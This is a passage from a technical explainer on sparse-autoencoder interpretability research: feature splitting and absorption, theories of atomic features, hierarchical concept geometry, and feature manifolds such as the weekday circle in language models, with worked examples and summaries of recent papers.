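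Peng and colleagues checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean, so the open question is whether real activations meet the assumptions. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) shows why the assumptions matter. Suppose that half of all observations are u and half are v. One explanation has two equally common concepts, one producing u and the other v. In another explanation, the first concept is present three-quarters of the time and produces u in two cases out of three and v in the third, while the second concept is present the remaining quarter of the time and always produces v. Both explanations fit the data, but they assign different concepts to v. The answer can be unique only if the assumptions restrict which explanations are allowed.

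*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) develops a separate theory of atoms, and its proof of uniqueness also requires extra conditions. Nelson and colleagues note that researchers know little about whether trained autoencoders learn dictionaries that meet such conditions.

### What a smaller dictionary should contain

Real dictionaries may have far fewer latents than the model has atoms, and their reconstructions are not exact. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. It applies to any dictionary of m latents, with at most K active at once, whose reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

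Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. The dictionary recovers atom i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C does not depend on m or M. Recovery means that some latent has nearly the atom's direction and fires on nearly the same inputs. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer atoms meet the condition. A larger dictionary should therefore keep the common atoms of a smaller one and add rarer ones.

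In an analogy from Peng and colleagues, someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk could save a word by calling the pair a "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, that person would need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". Using separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" is just as brief. The theorem likewise requires that any two atoms sometimes occur apart.

The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common atom has a share proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows only with the square root of the dictionary size m. A dictionary 100 times larger has ten times as many guaranteed atoms, so the guaranteed fraction of its latents falls by a factor of ten. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger fraction in simulations and think a stronger theorem is possible.

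Hierarchies break the requirement that atoms occur apart, because a child never occurs without its parent. A third theorem extends the principle to families of one parent and two children, with exactly one child active whenever the parent is. If a family is common enough, the dictionary has one latent that fires with the parent and one that fires with each child. The theorem fixes when these latents fire but not their exact directions, because the same activation can be written in many ways:

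z_p p + z_c c = (z_p + λz_c) p + z_c (c − λp)

Here p and c are the directions of parent and child, z_p and z_c are their strengths, and λ is any number. If λ is zero or more, both latents still fire on the same inputs. If λ is −1, the parent latent's strength becomes z_p − z_c and the child latent's direction becomes c + p. This is absorption, and the parent latent does not fire when the two strengths are equal.

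Peng and colleagues rule out absorption by assuming that the child feature can be stronger than the parent. When it is, absorption would require the parent latent to have a negative strength, which the autoencoder does not allow. So the theorem rules out "short" absorbing "starts with S" only if "short" can be the stronger of the two features inside the model.

Dorrell reaches the opposite conclusion about hierarchies. He proves that under the ordinary sparsity penalty, the best dictionary never contains a latent that fires only when another one does. For example, it cannot contain both a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent unless their directions are the same. He checked about 3,700 latents in an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary and found no pair that broke his conditions.

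The two proofs are compatible because they concern different losses. Dorrell's loss penalizes all activity, so it always favors replacing two active latents with one. In Peng and colleagues' version, an input may use up to K latents without penalty, so using fewer doesn't lower the loss. Whether a dictionary keeps a general latent alongside a specific one can therefore depend on how the researcher enforces sparsity.

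### One, two and three latents for pets

Peng and colleagues illustrate splitting with three atoms: pet, cat and dog. Their directions are at right angles. A text about a cat has the activation pet + cat, and a text about a dog has pet + dog, with every strength equal to 1. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the best dictionaries of one, two and three latents are:

| Latents | Directions | On a cat text | On a dog text | Squared error |
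|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2 pet + cat + dog) / √6 | fires at 1.22 | fires at 1.22 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (pet + cat) / √2 and (pet + dog) / √2 | only the first fires, at 1.41 | only the second fires, at 1.41 | 0 |
| 3 | pet, cat and dog | pet and cat fire at 1 | pet and dog fire at 1 | 0 |

A dictionary with one latent learns a general "pet" latent, which reconstructs every text as pet + ½ cat + ½ dog. With two latents, neither fires on both cat and dog texts, so the general latent seems to have split. With three, the dictionary has the general latent again, plus one latent for each animal.

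Peng and colleagues call the mixed directions molecules. In their account, a small dictionary has one molecule for the whole family, a medium one has a molecule for each parent and child, and a large one has the atoms. They therefore treat splitting as a temporary stage at intermediate sizes and call it mesoscale splitting.

Variation in strength creates the incentive for the general latent to return. In the table, two latents already rebuild both texts exactly, with only one active at a time, so a third would bring no improvement. But suppose another text has "pet" at strength 1 and "cat" at only 0.5. The mixed latent's best fit is 0.75 of each, which leaves a squared error of 2 × 0.25² = 0.125. Separate latents for "pet" and "cat" reproduce the text exactly.

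The autoencoder can use separate latents for pet and cat only if both can be active at once. If it allows only one active latent per input, a third latent is more useful as another mixture of pet and cat in different proportions. The general latent therefore returns only if the dictionary has enough latents and enough of them can be active at once.

### Three tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, which turn each text into one vector so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. They used Google's Gemini Embedding 2, whose vectors have 3,072 numbers, and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, whose vectors have 4,096. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained Top-K autoencoders of nine sizes, doubling from 512 to 131,072 latents. The number of latents active for each text rose with autoencoder size, from 32 to 64 and then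 to 128.

The first prediction is that many latents in a small dictionary have a match in every larger one. The researchers paired the small dictionary's latents one to one with those in each larger dictionary and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In a dictionary with 4,096 directions, 73% for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When they compared firing patterns instead of directions, the figures were 60% and 66%.

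As the theory predicts, the persistent latents also tended to fire more often than the others. In dictionaries of 16,384 latents or more, a randomly chosen persistent latent fired more often than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80 to 92% of the time.

The share of persistent latents did not rise steadily with size, however. For three Gemini dictionaries, the researchers also trained a second copy with a different random seed, which shows how much changes when the size stays the same:

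| Dictionary size | Directions matched in every larger dictionary | Directions matched in a second run of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 303 (59%) | 470 (92%) |
| 4,096 | 2,974 (73%) | 3,564 (87%) |
| 32,768 | 15,881 (48%) | 17,856 (54%) |

The number of persistent directions grows, as the recovery principle predicts. But nearly half of the directions in the largest of these dictionaries have no match even in a second run on the same data. At that size, most of the directions that fail to persist may do so because training runs vary, not because features split.

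The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different texts share the atoms that are common in both texts. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, depending on which two collections were compared. As a baseline, they used principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of these matched, and the median was 1%.

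This is good evidence that the dictionaries share something that principal components miss. The baseline is easy to beat, though, because a small change in the data can rotate two components of similar variance into quite different directions. The collections also overlapped, since one contained the other four, although two of the pairs had no dataset in common.

To test the third prediction, which concerns hierarchies, the researchers used three sets of labels: the first letter and first two letters of 200,000 words, the countries and continents of 69,182 cities, and the biological classification of 123,495 species. For each category, they chose the single latent and threshold that detected it best in one half of the data, then measured the F1 score in the other half. At every level of the three hierarchies, the average score was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

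The result for cities does not rule out absorption, because it shows that the dictionary has latents for both levels but not that both fire on the same text. City names alone did not produce reliable continent latents at any size, so the researchers embedded questions such as "what continent is [city] in" and used a different question for countries.

In the largest Gemini dictionary, they also found 114,762 pairs of latents in which one usually fires whenever the other does, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. This suggests that large dictionaries contain broad latents as well as narrow ones. But they counted pairs even when the broader latent was silent in up to about 30% of the cases where the narrower one fired, so some of the broader latents may be partly absorbed.

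An earlier version of the work, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, included a fourth prediction, that dictionaries for different models share features. In the later version, about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents for Gemini (8%) had firing patterns that matched those of Nemotron latents at the 0.7 threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, about 21% did. Some of the shared latents were quite specific, such as those for trigonometric half-angle identities and species of milkvetch.

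### The letter "a" disappears and returns

Words beginning with "a" give the clearest real example of temporary splitting. At each dictionary size, Peng and colleagues found the best latent for "starts with a" and measured how many words it caught among those beginning with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as":

| Dictionary size | Active latents allowed | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
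| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, the "a" latent failed to activate on most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". Each of those groups had its own latent, which activated on 78 to 89% of the group's words and whose direction included a good part of the general "a" direction. "Short" and "starts with S" show the same pattern. In the largest dictionary, the general latent again activated on nearly all the words, while separate latents for the four groups activated on 75 to 87% of theirs. The F1 score for "a" falls and then rises as the dictionary grows.

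The largest dictionary also had four times as many active latents as the middle one, so the extra active latents, rather than its size, may have brought the general latent back. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active latents at every size they retested, the U shape disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from limiting active latents too tightly. Their conclusion agrees with the first-letter experiments on Gemma 2.

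Loosening the autoencoder's limit closed the gap in the "a" latent without any change to the model, which is strong evidence that the gap came from the autoencoder. The result is weaker evidence for the sequence in the pet example, where the general latent returns because the dictionary has grown, since a looser limit was enough for the letter "a".

Peng and colleagues compared the directions of 22 latents for "a" and its two-letter groups. The median similarity between them fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the largest. This drop would be expected if latents that combined several features, including a shared one, were replaced by latents for the separate features. But the number of active latents also doubled between the two dictionaries, so the same difficulty affects this result.

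### What the evidence can support

Researchers have mostly studied splitting and absorption in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. Features could be more stable in embedding models, which represent the meaning of whole texts, than in the middle of a model that predicts the next token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

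The theory is also loose, because it predicts that many latents persist but not how many. Its guarantee covers only the most common atoms, so it is consistent with the 30% of directions that do not persist at 4,096 latents, and would also have been consistent with 50%. Peng and colleagues simulated data from 3,072 atoms grouped in families and gave the autoencoders the correct number of active latents. In these simulations, the share of directions that persist rose from 62% at 128 latents to 92% at 2,048, even with a stricter threshold of 0.8. In the embedding models, it fell between 4,096 and 32,768 latents. The comparison between seeds suggests that incomplete training could explain the difference, but the absence of a fixed list of atoms could also explain it.

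A similarity of 0.7 is also too low to distinguish an atom from some molecules. Like "blue square", the direction (pet + cat)/√2 has a similarity just above 0.7 with each of its two parts. Suppose one dictionary has only the mixed latents for cats and dogs, and a larger one has separate atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog". Both mixed latents then count as persistent, one matched with "cat" and the other with "dog". The persistence score is 100%, although only the larger dictionary has a general "pet" latent. Comparing firing patterns would not reveal the change either, because the mixed latent for cats and the "cat" atom fire on the same texts.

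Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions almost never have a similarity above even 0.1, so a match at 0.7 is good evidence that two latents are related, but not that they are the same unit. Peng and colleagues also ran the test at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8, and with a stricter rule that counted a pair only if neither latent had another possible partner. A threshold of 0.8 excludes an even mixture of two atoms, but the figure of about 70% comes from the 0.7 threshold.

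The molecular model is also partly circular. To show that latents in smaller dictionaries are molecules, Peng and colleagues write those latents' directions as sums of directions from the largest dictionary. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 fired on the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers. Its direction was close to a sum of 17 directions from the largest dictionary, and the main ones looked purer, with separate latents for the films and the electrical devices.

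This makes the latent look like a mixture, but only if the latents in the largest dictionary are the basic units. An even larger dictionary might break those up too. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the largest dictionary's latents proxies for atoms. They describe the molecular model as a sketch that still needs systematic testing.

### Two readings of the same dictionaries

Leask and colleagues used stitching and came to doubt that dictionaries settle, while Peng and colleagues used matching and came to think that many latents do. The conclusions differ partly because Leask and colleagues measured how many latents in a larger dictionary have a counterpart in a smaller one, whereas Peng and colleagues measured how many in the smaller one have a counterpart in the larger. If a dictionary of 1,000 latents keeps all of them when it grows to 2,000, the persistence score is 100%,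 yet half of the larger dictionary is new. The novel latents that stitching revealed fit the recovery principle, which predicts that a larger dictionary should add rarer atoms.

In the meta-SAE results, latents shared more structure as dictionaries grew. This is harder to reconcile with the atomic theory, under which composite latents should become rarer. Peng and colleagues would answer that the GPT-2 dictionaries were too sparse. Those dictionaries were trained with the ordinary sparsity penalty, which by Dorrell's argument favors composites at any size, so enlarging the dictionary without relaxing the penalty just allows more of them.

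Peng and colleagues make the same diagnosis of the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, whose sparsity penalty they consider too strong. They think neighbouring latents for places in San Francisco each combine a shared component for the region with a component for the particular place. With more active latents and enough training, they expect the dictionary to learn one latent for the region and separate latents for the places, whose directions would no longer cluster.

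Researchers could decide between the two readings by training increasingly large dictionaries on a residual stream, with a large, fixed number of active latents, and applying a meta-SAE to each. If the model has atoms, the share of the directions that the meta-SAE can rebuild should fall towards the level expected for unrelated directions as the dictionaries grow. If there is no natural stopping point, the share should stay high or keep rising.

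Researchers could also compare how simply each dictionary describes the other. In the world of coloured shapes, two basic directions rebuild "blue square" exactly, but the three combined latents that include blue rebuild only 75% of the squared length of "blue", and all nine combined latents rebuild only 83%. The basic directions therefore describe the combined latents more simply than the combined latents describe them. A similar imbalance between real dictionaries would be evidence about which latents are closer to atoms, without assuming that the largest dictionary contains the atoms.

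The result should also hold across reasonable limits on the number of active latents. For Gemini at 32,768 latents, doubling the limit from 64 to 128 left only 50% of directions with a match, but changing only the seed left 54%. Any effect of the limit will be hard to separate from chance until training runs produce more similar directions. A control with a randomised embedding model would also help, since common latents might persist only because some kinds of text are common.

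If a model has a fixed list of atoms, a dictionary should stop gaining new features once it is large enough. The embedding dictionaries were still gaining rarer latents at a size of 131,072, so they had not reached that point. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports such a plateau with a different method, which breaks a model's weights into components instead of its activations. The method used between 6,500 and 7,000 components in one language model, however much capacity it was given. The paper compares this method with transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a layer's output. The transcoders kept splitting their features as they grew.

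The researchers saw the same pattern in a smaller language model and in toy models whose true components they knew. This suggests that decomposing a model need not lead to endless splitting. But a component of the weights is part of how the model computes and need not correspond to a single concept, so a fixed number of components does not imply a fixed number of concepts.

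## Does the model itself represent concepts as separate categories?

A gap in a latent can come from the autoencoder, so evidence about the model has to come from the model's own activations and outputs. Chanin and colleagues could tell that the "starts with S" latent missed "short" only because a linear probe found the letter in the same activation and the model's answer depended on it. Absorption is therefore evidence, at least for first letters, that the model has a category the latent fails to match.

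### What a probe can establish

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and assigns the activation to a category if the sum is above a threshold. The weights and the threshold are learned from examples that people have labelled, so a probe always produces a boundary, whether or not the model has one. With few enough examples, it can learn a meaningless category. In a space of d dimensions, a flat boundary can reproduce any labelling of d + 1 points, unless the points are arranged in a special way. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so a probe could perfectly fit random labels on about 2,300 words.

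Chanin and colleagues trained their probes on 80% of the words and tested them on the other 20%. Random labels would not carry over to new words, so this test rules out a meaningless category. But the first-letter task has 26 separate answers, so it could hardly have revealed a category with blurred boundaries. Spelling itself also has no borderline cases, since a word either begins with S or does not.

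Some concepts, such as honesty and danger, come in degrees. Suppose a model represents danger as a strength between 0 and 10 along one direction. One team labels every text above 3 as dangerous, and another labels every text above 6. Probes trained on each team's labels will find the same direction, and each will score perfectly on its own team's labels. Their success would show that the model represents degrees of danger, but the teams chose the thresholds. It would also be unclear whether a "danger" latent that did not activate on a text at strength 4 had missed anything, since the teams would label that text differently.

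Chanin and colleagues worry most about absorption in latents for bias or deception, where a researcher needs to catch every case. The probe is also a weaker standard for these concepts, because people disagree about which cases count. A better test for a boundary is to change an activation gradually and watch the output. If the model has a sharp category, the output should barely change within the category and change quickly at its edge.

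### Detecting, separating and approximating a concept

Even when a concept has clear cases, a latent can match it in a weaker or stronger sense. Zhang, Lin and colleagues treat a concept as a set of examples and define three kinds of match. Each applies to a single latent or a group of latents that must all fire together.

- *Detection*: the group fires on every example of the concept, though it may fire on other things too.
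- *Separation*: the group fires on every example and on nothing else in the data.
- *Approximation*: the region of activation space in which the group fires has nearly the same shape as the concept, even where there are no data.

The latent for S does not even detect its concept, because it misses "short". A latent for animals detects dogs but does not separate them from cats. A latent can also separate a concept from others without coming close to approximating it. If the data contain only cats and dogs, a latent can separate the dogs with a flat boundary anywhere in the gap between the two groups. It will then fire on everything on the dogs' side, which might include trucks if there were any. Many boundaries fit the same examples, so perfect separation does not show where the model's own boundary lies, or whether it has one.

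Zhang, Lin and colleagues also prove which concepts the latents of an ordinary ReLU autoencoder could separate. This depends on the concept's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all its examples. One latent can separate a concept only if there is a gap between the concept's hull and the hull of all other inputs. A group of latents can separate it under the weaker condition that no other input lies inside the concept's hull or right up against it.

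For example, if other breeds surround the greyhounds, no single flat boundary can isolate them, but three boundaries forming a triangle can. If a few whippets lie among the greyhounds, no group of latents can isolate the greyhounds, however large the dictionary. Splitting a general latent into narrower ones therefore can't always recover a subcategory. These results describe what suitable latents could do, not what the latents that training produces actually do. They also don't cover Top-K autoencoders, whose latents can fire in regions with more complicated shapes.

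The match between concepts and latents can also be many-to-many. In one of their examples, three latents fire on every tiger, and one of the three also fires on every car. It is correct to say both that "tiger" corresponds to three latents and that one of those latents corresponds to "tigers and cars". The dictionary's closest description of a tiger is the set of inputs on which all three latents fire. If that set also includes leopards, the dictionary does not distinguish the two animals.

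Ten latents, taken singly or in pairs, allow up to 10 + 45 = 55 such descriptions, so the number of latents is not the number of concepts. A latent for tigers and cars also need not be a mixture of separate concepts in the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues argue that a latent looks mixed only relative to the human vocabulary. It would therefore be doubtful that the latents *are* the model's concepts even if every training run produced the same dictionary.

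### Coarse and fine categories together

An autoencoder trained with a penalty on activity often has to use either a general latent or a specific one, but the language model itself may be able to represent both the general concept and the specific one. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the linear representation hypothesis from contrasts such as male and female to categories such as "animal", which have no natural opposite. They tested the result on Gemma and Llama 3 with more than 900 nested concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

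In their account, the step from a general concept to a more specific one is at right angles to the general concept. A simplified example is:

animal = (2, 0, 0)

bird = (2, 1, 0)

mammal = (2, 0, 1)

All three vectors have the same value, 2, along the "animal" direction. Changing a bird into a mammal changes the other two coordinates but not the "animal" one. A single vector can therefore represent both the general and the specific category, without either being switched off. Park and colleagues also found that the members of a simple category form a simplex, which is a triangle for three members, a tetrahedron for four, and so on.

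These shapes may be less informative than they look. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same right angles and shapes turn up practically everywhere, even where they should not. Directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles by default, and any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron. Such findings therefore need a comparison with random groups of words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method applies only to the layer that turns activations into scores for the next token, and only to concepts that are a single token, so it can't show how a model represents the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player.

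*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) gives firmer support for nested categories and doesn't rely on exact right angles. It uses how often words appear near each other in text to predict that the main directions of variation should separate a family of words into broad groups first, then into finer ones.

For example, suppose that robin and sparrow have a similarity of 0.6, as do salmon and trout, while each bird has a similarity of 0.2 with each fish. Each word has a similarity of 1 with itself. The contrast between birds and fish then accounts for 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2 units of variation. The contrasts between robin and sparrow and between salmon and trout each account for 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 units. The direction with the most variation therefore separates birds from fish, and the next two separate the species within each group.

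The paper found this pattern in word2vec, an early method that represents words as vectors based on the words that appear near them, and then in large language models. It concludes that the hierarchical geometry is real and robust. If so, it is a mistake to ask whether a model's concept is "bird" or "robin", because the same activations distinguish both.

A fixed list of categories can include both broad and narrow ones, so this is not yet evidence that the model lacks a fixed level of detail. For that, the levels themselves would have to be arbitrary. In the four-word example they are not, because the similarities fall into two levels with a clear gap between 1.2 and 0.4. If similarity fell off gradually, the number of levels would depend on which cutoffs someone chose.

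The categories also don't have to form a tree. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that some latents need several parents, and they train an autoencoder that chooses none, one or more for each latent. The method also requires a child to improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents provide together. In the world of coloured shapes, "blue square" would fail this requirement because it adds nothing to "blue" plus "square". The requirement therefore helps distinguish a real subcategory with two parents from a mere combination. Because it tests latents, it provides only indirect evidence about the model.

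### The weekday circle

Some concepts, such as temperature, colour and time of day, vary continuously. A model might represent each of these as a curve or surface, called a feature manifold, instead of as a set of separate directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* describes the best-known candidate, in which the days of the week are arranged in a circle.

Engels and colleagues needed a way to tell a real two-dimensional feature from two ordinary features plotted together. They call a feature reducible if a rotation and a shift can turn it into either of two things:

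- *independent parts*, so that knowing one says nothing about the other, as might be true of the latitude and longitude of a place; or
- *parts that never occur together*, as with a list of dog breeds in which each input has exactly one.

A continuous circle is neither. Its horizontal coordinate limits what the vertical one can be, and both are nonzero almost everywhere.

To find such features, they grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the shapes that resulted. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Out of 1,000 groups, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined irreducibility score.

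They then tested whether models use the circles. Prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" require arithmetic that wraps around. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. For each problem, the researchers replaced the day's or month's point on the circle with the point for another, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did, so the position on the circle was nearly all that the later layers needed. GPT-2 also has the weekday circle but solved only 8 of the weekday problems, so finding a circle in a model does not show that the model can compute with it.

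### Covering a circle with latents

Each latent has only one direction, so it cannot represent a circle by itself. Two directions at right angles could span the circle, but nearly every point would then need two active latents. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so Engels and colleagues expect an autoencoder to learn many directions around the circle instead, in a pattern called tiling, with each direction covering a small arc.

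Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary has n equally spaced directions, only one of which may be active. A point at angle φ from the nearest direction is best rebuilt by a latent with strength cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin² φ. The angle φ is never more than π/n, and averaging over all points gives

mean squared error = 1/2 − n · sin(2π/n) / (4π)

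| Directions on the circle | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 0.013 |
| 32 | 0.003 |

Each doubling of the number of arcs divides the error by about four, but the error never reaches zero. A larger dictionary can always improve by splitting its arcs again, so splitting has no natural end in this case. This is partly because of the model itself, where the concept has no separate parts.

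If two latents can be active at once, four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point exactly. If each active latent adds λ to the loss, this solution has a loss of about 2λ, while 16 arcs have a loss of 0.013 + λ. Tiling with 16 arcs is better only if λ is above 0.013. Endless splitting therefore requires both a continuous concept and a strong enough preference for sparse descriptions.

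### When tiling stops

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) treat a dictionary's latents as a limited supply. Each additional latent can represent a rare feature that the dictionary still lacks or help tile a common manifold more finely, whichever lowers the loss more.

They assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α) and that n latents reduce the loss on a feature in proportion to 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in step with the number of latents, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

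N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many latents capture only about five times as many features. In one simulation with a single such manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents captured 3 million features.

The error in the circle example falls as 1/n², so β is 2 and tiling soon stops being worthwhile. Spheres with more dimensions are harder to cover. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions, and the loss for the higher-dimensional spheres kept falling until there were at least 10,000 latents.

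But all the points on these spheres were the same distance from the centre. When the researchers let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension (four for a circle), one for each direction along each axis. Features in real models probably vary in strength too, and Engels and colleagues saw this in the weekday circle. Michaud and colleagues consider this variation the strongest argument that manifolds do not cause runaway splitting.

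Tiling may fail here because an ordinary latent's firing region has a flat boundary. If the boundary cuts off an arc of 22.5 degrees on each side of the latent's direction at radius 1, it cuts off about 62 degrees on each side at radius 2 and misses the circle of radius 0.5. Such a boundary can't isolate the same range of angles at every radius. The experiments used ReLU and JumpReLU encoders. The result may not extend to Top-K autoencoders, which could separate angles at any radius.

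Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling in Gemma Scope dictionaries. Latents that tile a manifold finely should have close neighbours, but in some of the dictionaries only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the dictionary they examined more closely, each of these neighbours was a latent that never fired. This is evidence against very fine tiling, but it doesn't rule out coarser tiling. Evenly spaced latents on a circle reach a similarity of 0.97 only if there are at least 26 of them, so a dictionary could tile many circles with a dozen latents each and still have no neighbours that close. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries waste latents in this way.

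### Manifolds in a trained language model

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) chose concepts that vary along a scale, such as age, temperature, colour and year, and collected activations from Llama 3.1 8B as each concept's value changed. The activations formed smooth curves and surfaces on which neighbouring points had similar meanings. Colours, for example, lay on a bowl-shaped surface arranged by hue and lightness.

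They distinguish three ways for a dictionary to represent such a surface:

- *Capture*: a small, fixed group of latents is active across the whole surface, and their strengths give the position on it.
- *Shattering*: different latents cover different patches, with little overlap.
- *Dilution*: many partly redundant latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the surface.

In artificial data with 48 known manifolds, the result depended on how many latents the autoencoder could use at once. Too few led to shattering and too many to dilution. The autoencoder captured the manifolds best with about four active latents, which matched how the researchers had built the data.

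In Llama, all five autoencoder designs needed many more latents to reconstruct a manifold than the manifold had dimensions, which indicates dilution. Individual latents still responded to particular parts of a manifold. Some latents for calendar years fired on a particular final digit, and others fired on a particular decade. Different weekday latents covered different days. A researcher who read the labels one by one would see "years ending in 7" and "the 1980s" and might conclude that the model has dozens of separate concepts for dates.

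Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains why two training runs disagree, since many different tilings can cover the same surface equally well. It can't be the whole explanation, because different tilings of a circle can still be similar enough to count as matching. If two dictionaries each cover a circle with four or more evenly spaced directions, every direction in one is within 45 degrees of a direction in the other, however the sets are rotated. Their similarity is then at least 0.707. Paulo and Belrose used a threshold of 0.7, so their test would have counted these latents as shared. Dictionaries can disagree more on surfaces with more dimensions.

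To check that the model uses the manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues moved activations step by step from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, so by the boundary test, the concept appears to have no boundary.

### Seven spokes

Later work showed that the weekday circle is less continuous than it had seemed. Engels and colleagues had noticed that the days sit at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them in ordinary data. They argued for continuity because phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the model uses the positions between the days.

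They first moved activations around the circle at a constant speed in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. When they intervened at layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. Few layers remain after that point to sharpen a difference, so a smooth response there is weak evidence that the concept itself is continuous. The same caution applies to other steering experiments, including the one by Bhalla and colleagues.

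Next, they looked for a concept that might occupy the gaps:

- *Time of day.* Clock times moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases about the weather moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.
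- *Uncertainty.* In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation did not settle between the two days. It stayed in line with one of them and moved 21 to 27% closer to the centre when the two were equally likely.
- *Ordinary text.* In nearly 33,000 excerpts from the web, activations for the same day were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from the surrounding text, which shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted that shift, seven separate clusters remained.

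Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven discrete states that happen to lie in a circle. The boundary claim therefore seems to be false for weekdays, because the model passes quickly from one category to the next. The tiling argument also does not hold here, because seven directions can reconstruct seven points exactly, and an eighth would not improve the reconstruction of the circle.

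One reason for caution is that the names of the days are themselves separate tokens. When the researchers excluded those tokens from the output, the staircase became shallower but did not disappear. They also relied on earlier findings that a model is less sensitive to small changes around the activations it normally produces, an effect nobody fully understands. Most importantly, there are only seven days, so one would expect a discrete representation. The argument for endless splitting depends on colour and other truly continuous concepts, which Gupta and colleagues leave for future work.

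### Circles made from separate features

Peng and colleagues, who hold that models are built from atomic features, reply to the work on manifolds that a circle in the activations might also arise from a list of ordinary features. They argue that if the atomic features carry all the information in an activation, the circle should appear in their strengths, without using their directions.

Suppose that each month has its own feature, and that a text about one month also activates the features of the two neighbouring months at half strength. A text about January is then represented by a list of twelve numbers, with 1 for January, 0.5 for December and February, and 0 elsewhere. The lists for the other months have the same pattern, shifted along. Because the features of neighbouring months activate together, the twelve lists form a perfect circle in calendar order when plotted along their two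 main directions of variation, even if all twelve feature directions are at right angles to one another.

Peng and colleagues tested this on their largest dictionary for Gemini Embedding 2. For each of the 366 dates in a leap year, they kept only the strengths of twelve latents related to months. These twelve numbers reproduced the geometry of the full 3,072-number embeddings. Eight latents did the same for 374 bright, saturated colours written as web colour codes. The colour latents also fired on descriptions of colours and on paintings, so they were not just detecting patterns in the codes.

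This shows that a smooth shape is compatible with a list of separate features, which removes one argument against such a list. It doesn't show that the list is correct, because the researchers picked the latents and the range of colours by looking at the results. The plotted strengths are also graded, and latents that covered a truly continuous circle with overlapping arcs would produce much the same picture.

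The two accounts imply different results for other dictionaries. If the model has twelve separate month features, larger dictionaries should keep those twelve and add features for something else, such as holidays. If the model represents the year as continuous and each of the twelve latents covers part of it, a larger dictionary with the same sparsity may use 20 or 30 latents, with boundaries in different places. The comparison would have to include colours as well as dates, because months and weekdays come in fixed numbers.

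### Comparison with human categories

Human concepts do not all have sharp boundaries either. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how typical various things were of their categories. People rated a robin as a very typical bird, and an orange as a more typical fruit than a squash. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg found that people are also unsure whether some things belong to a category at all.

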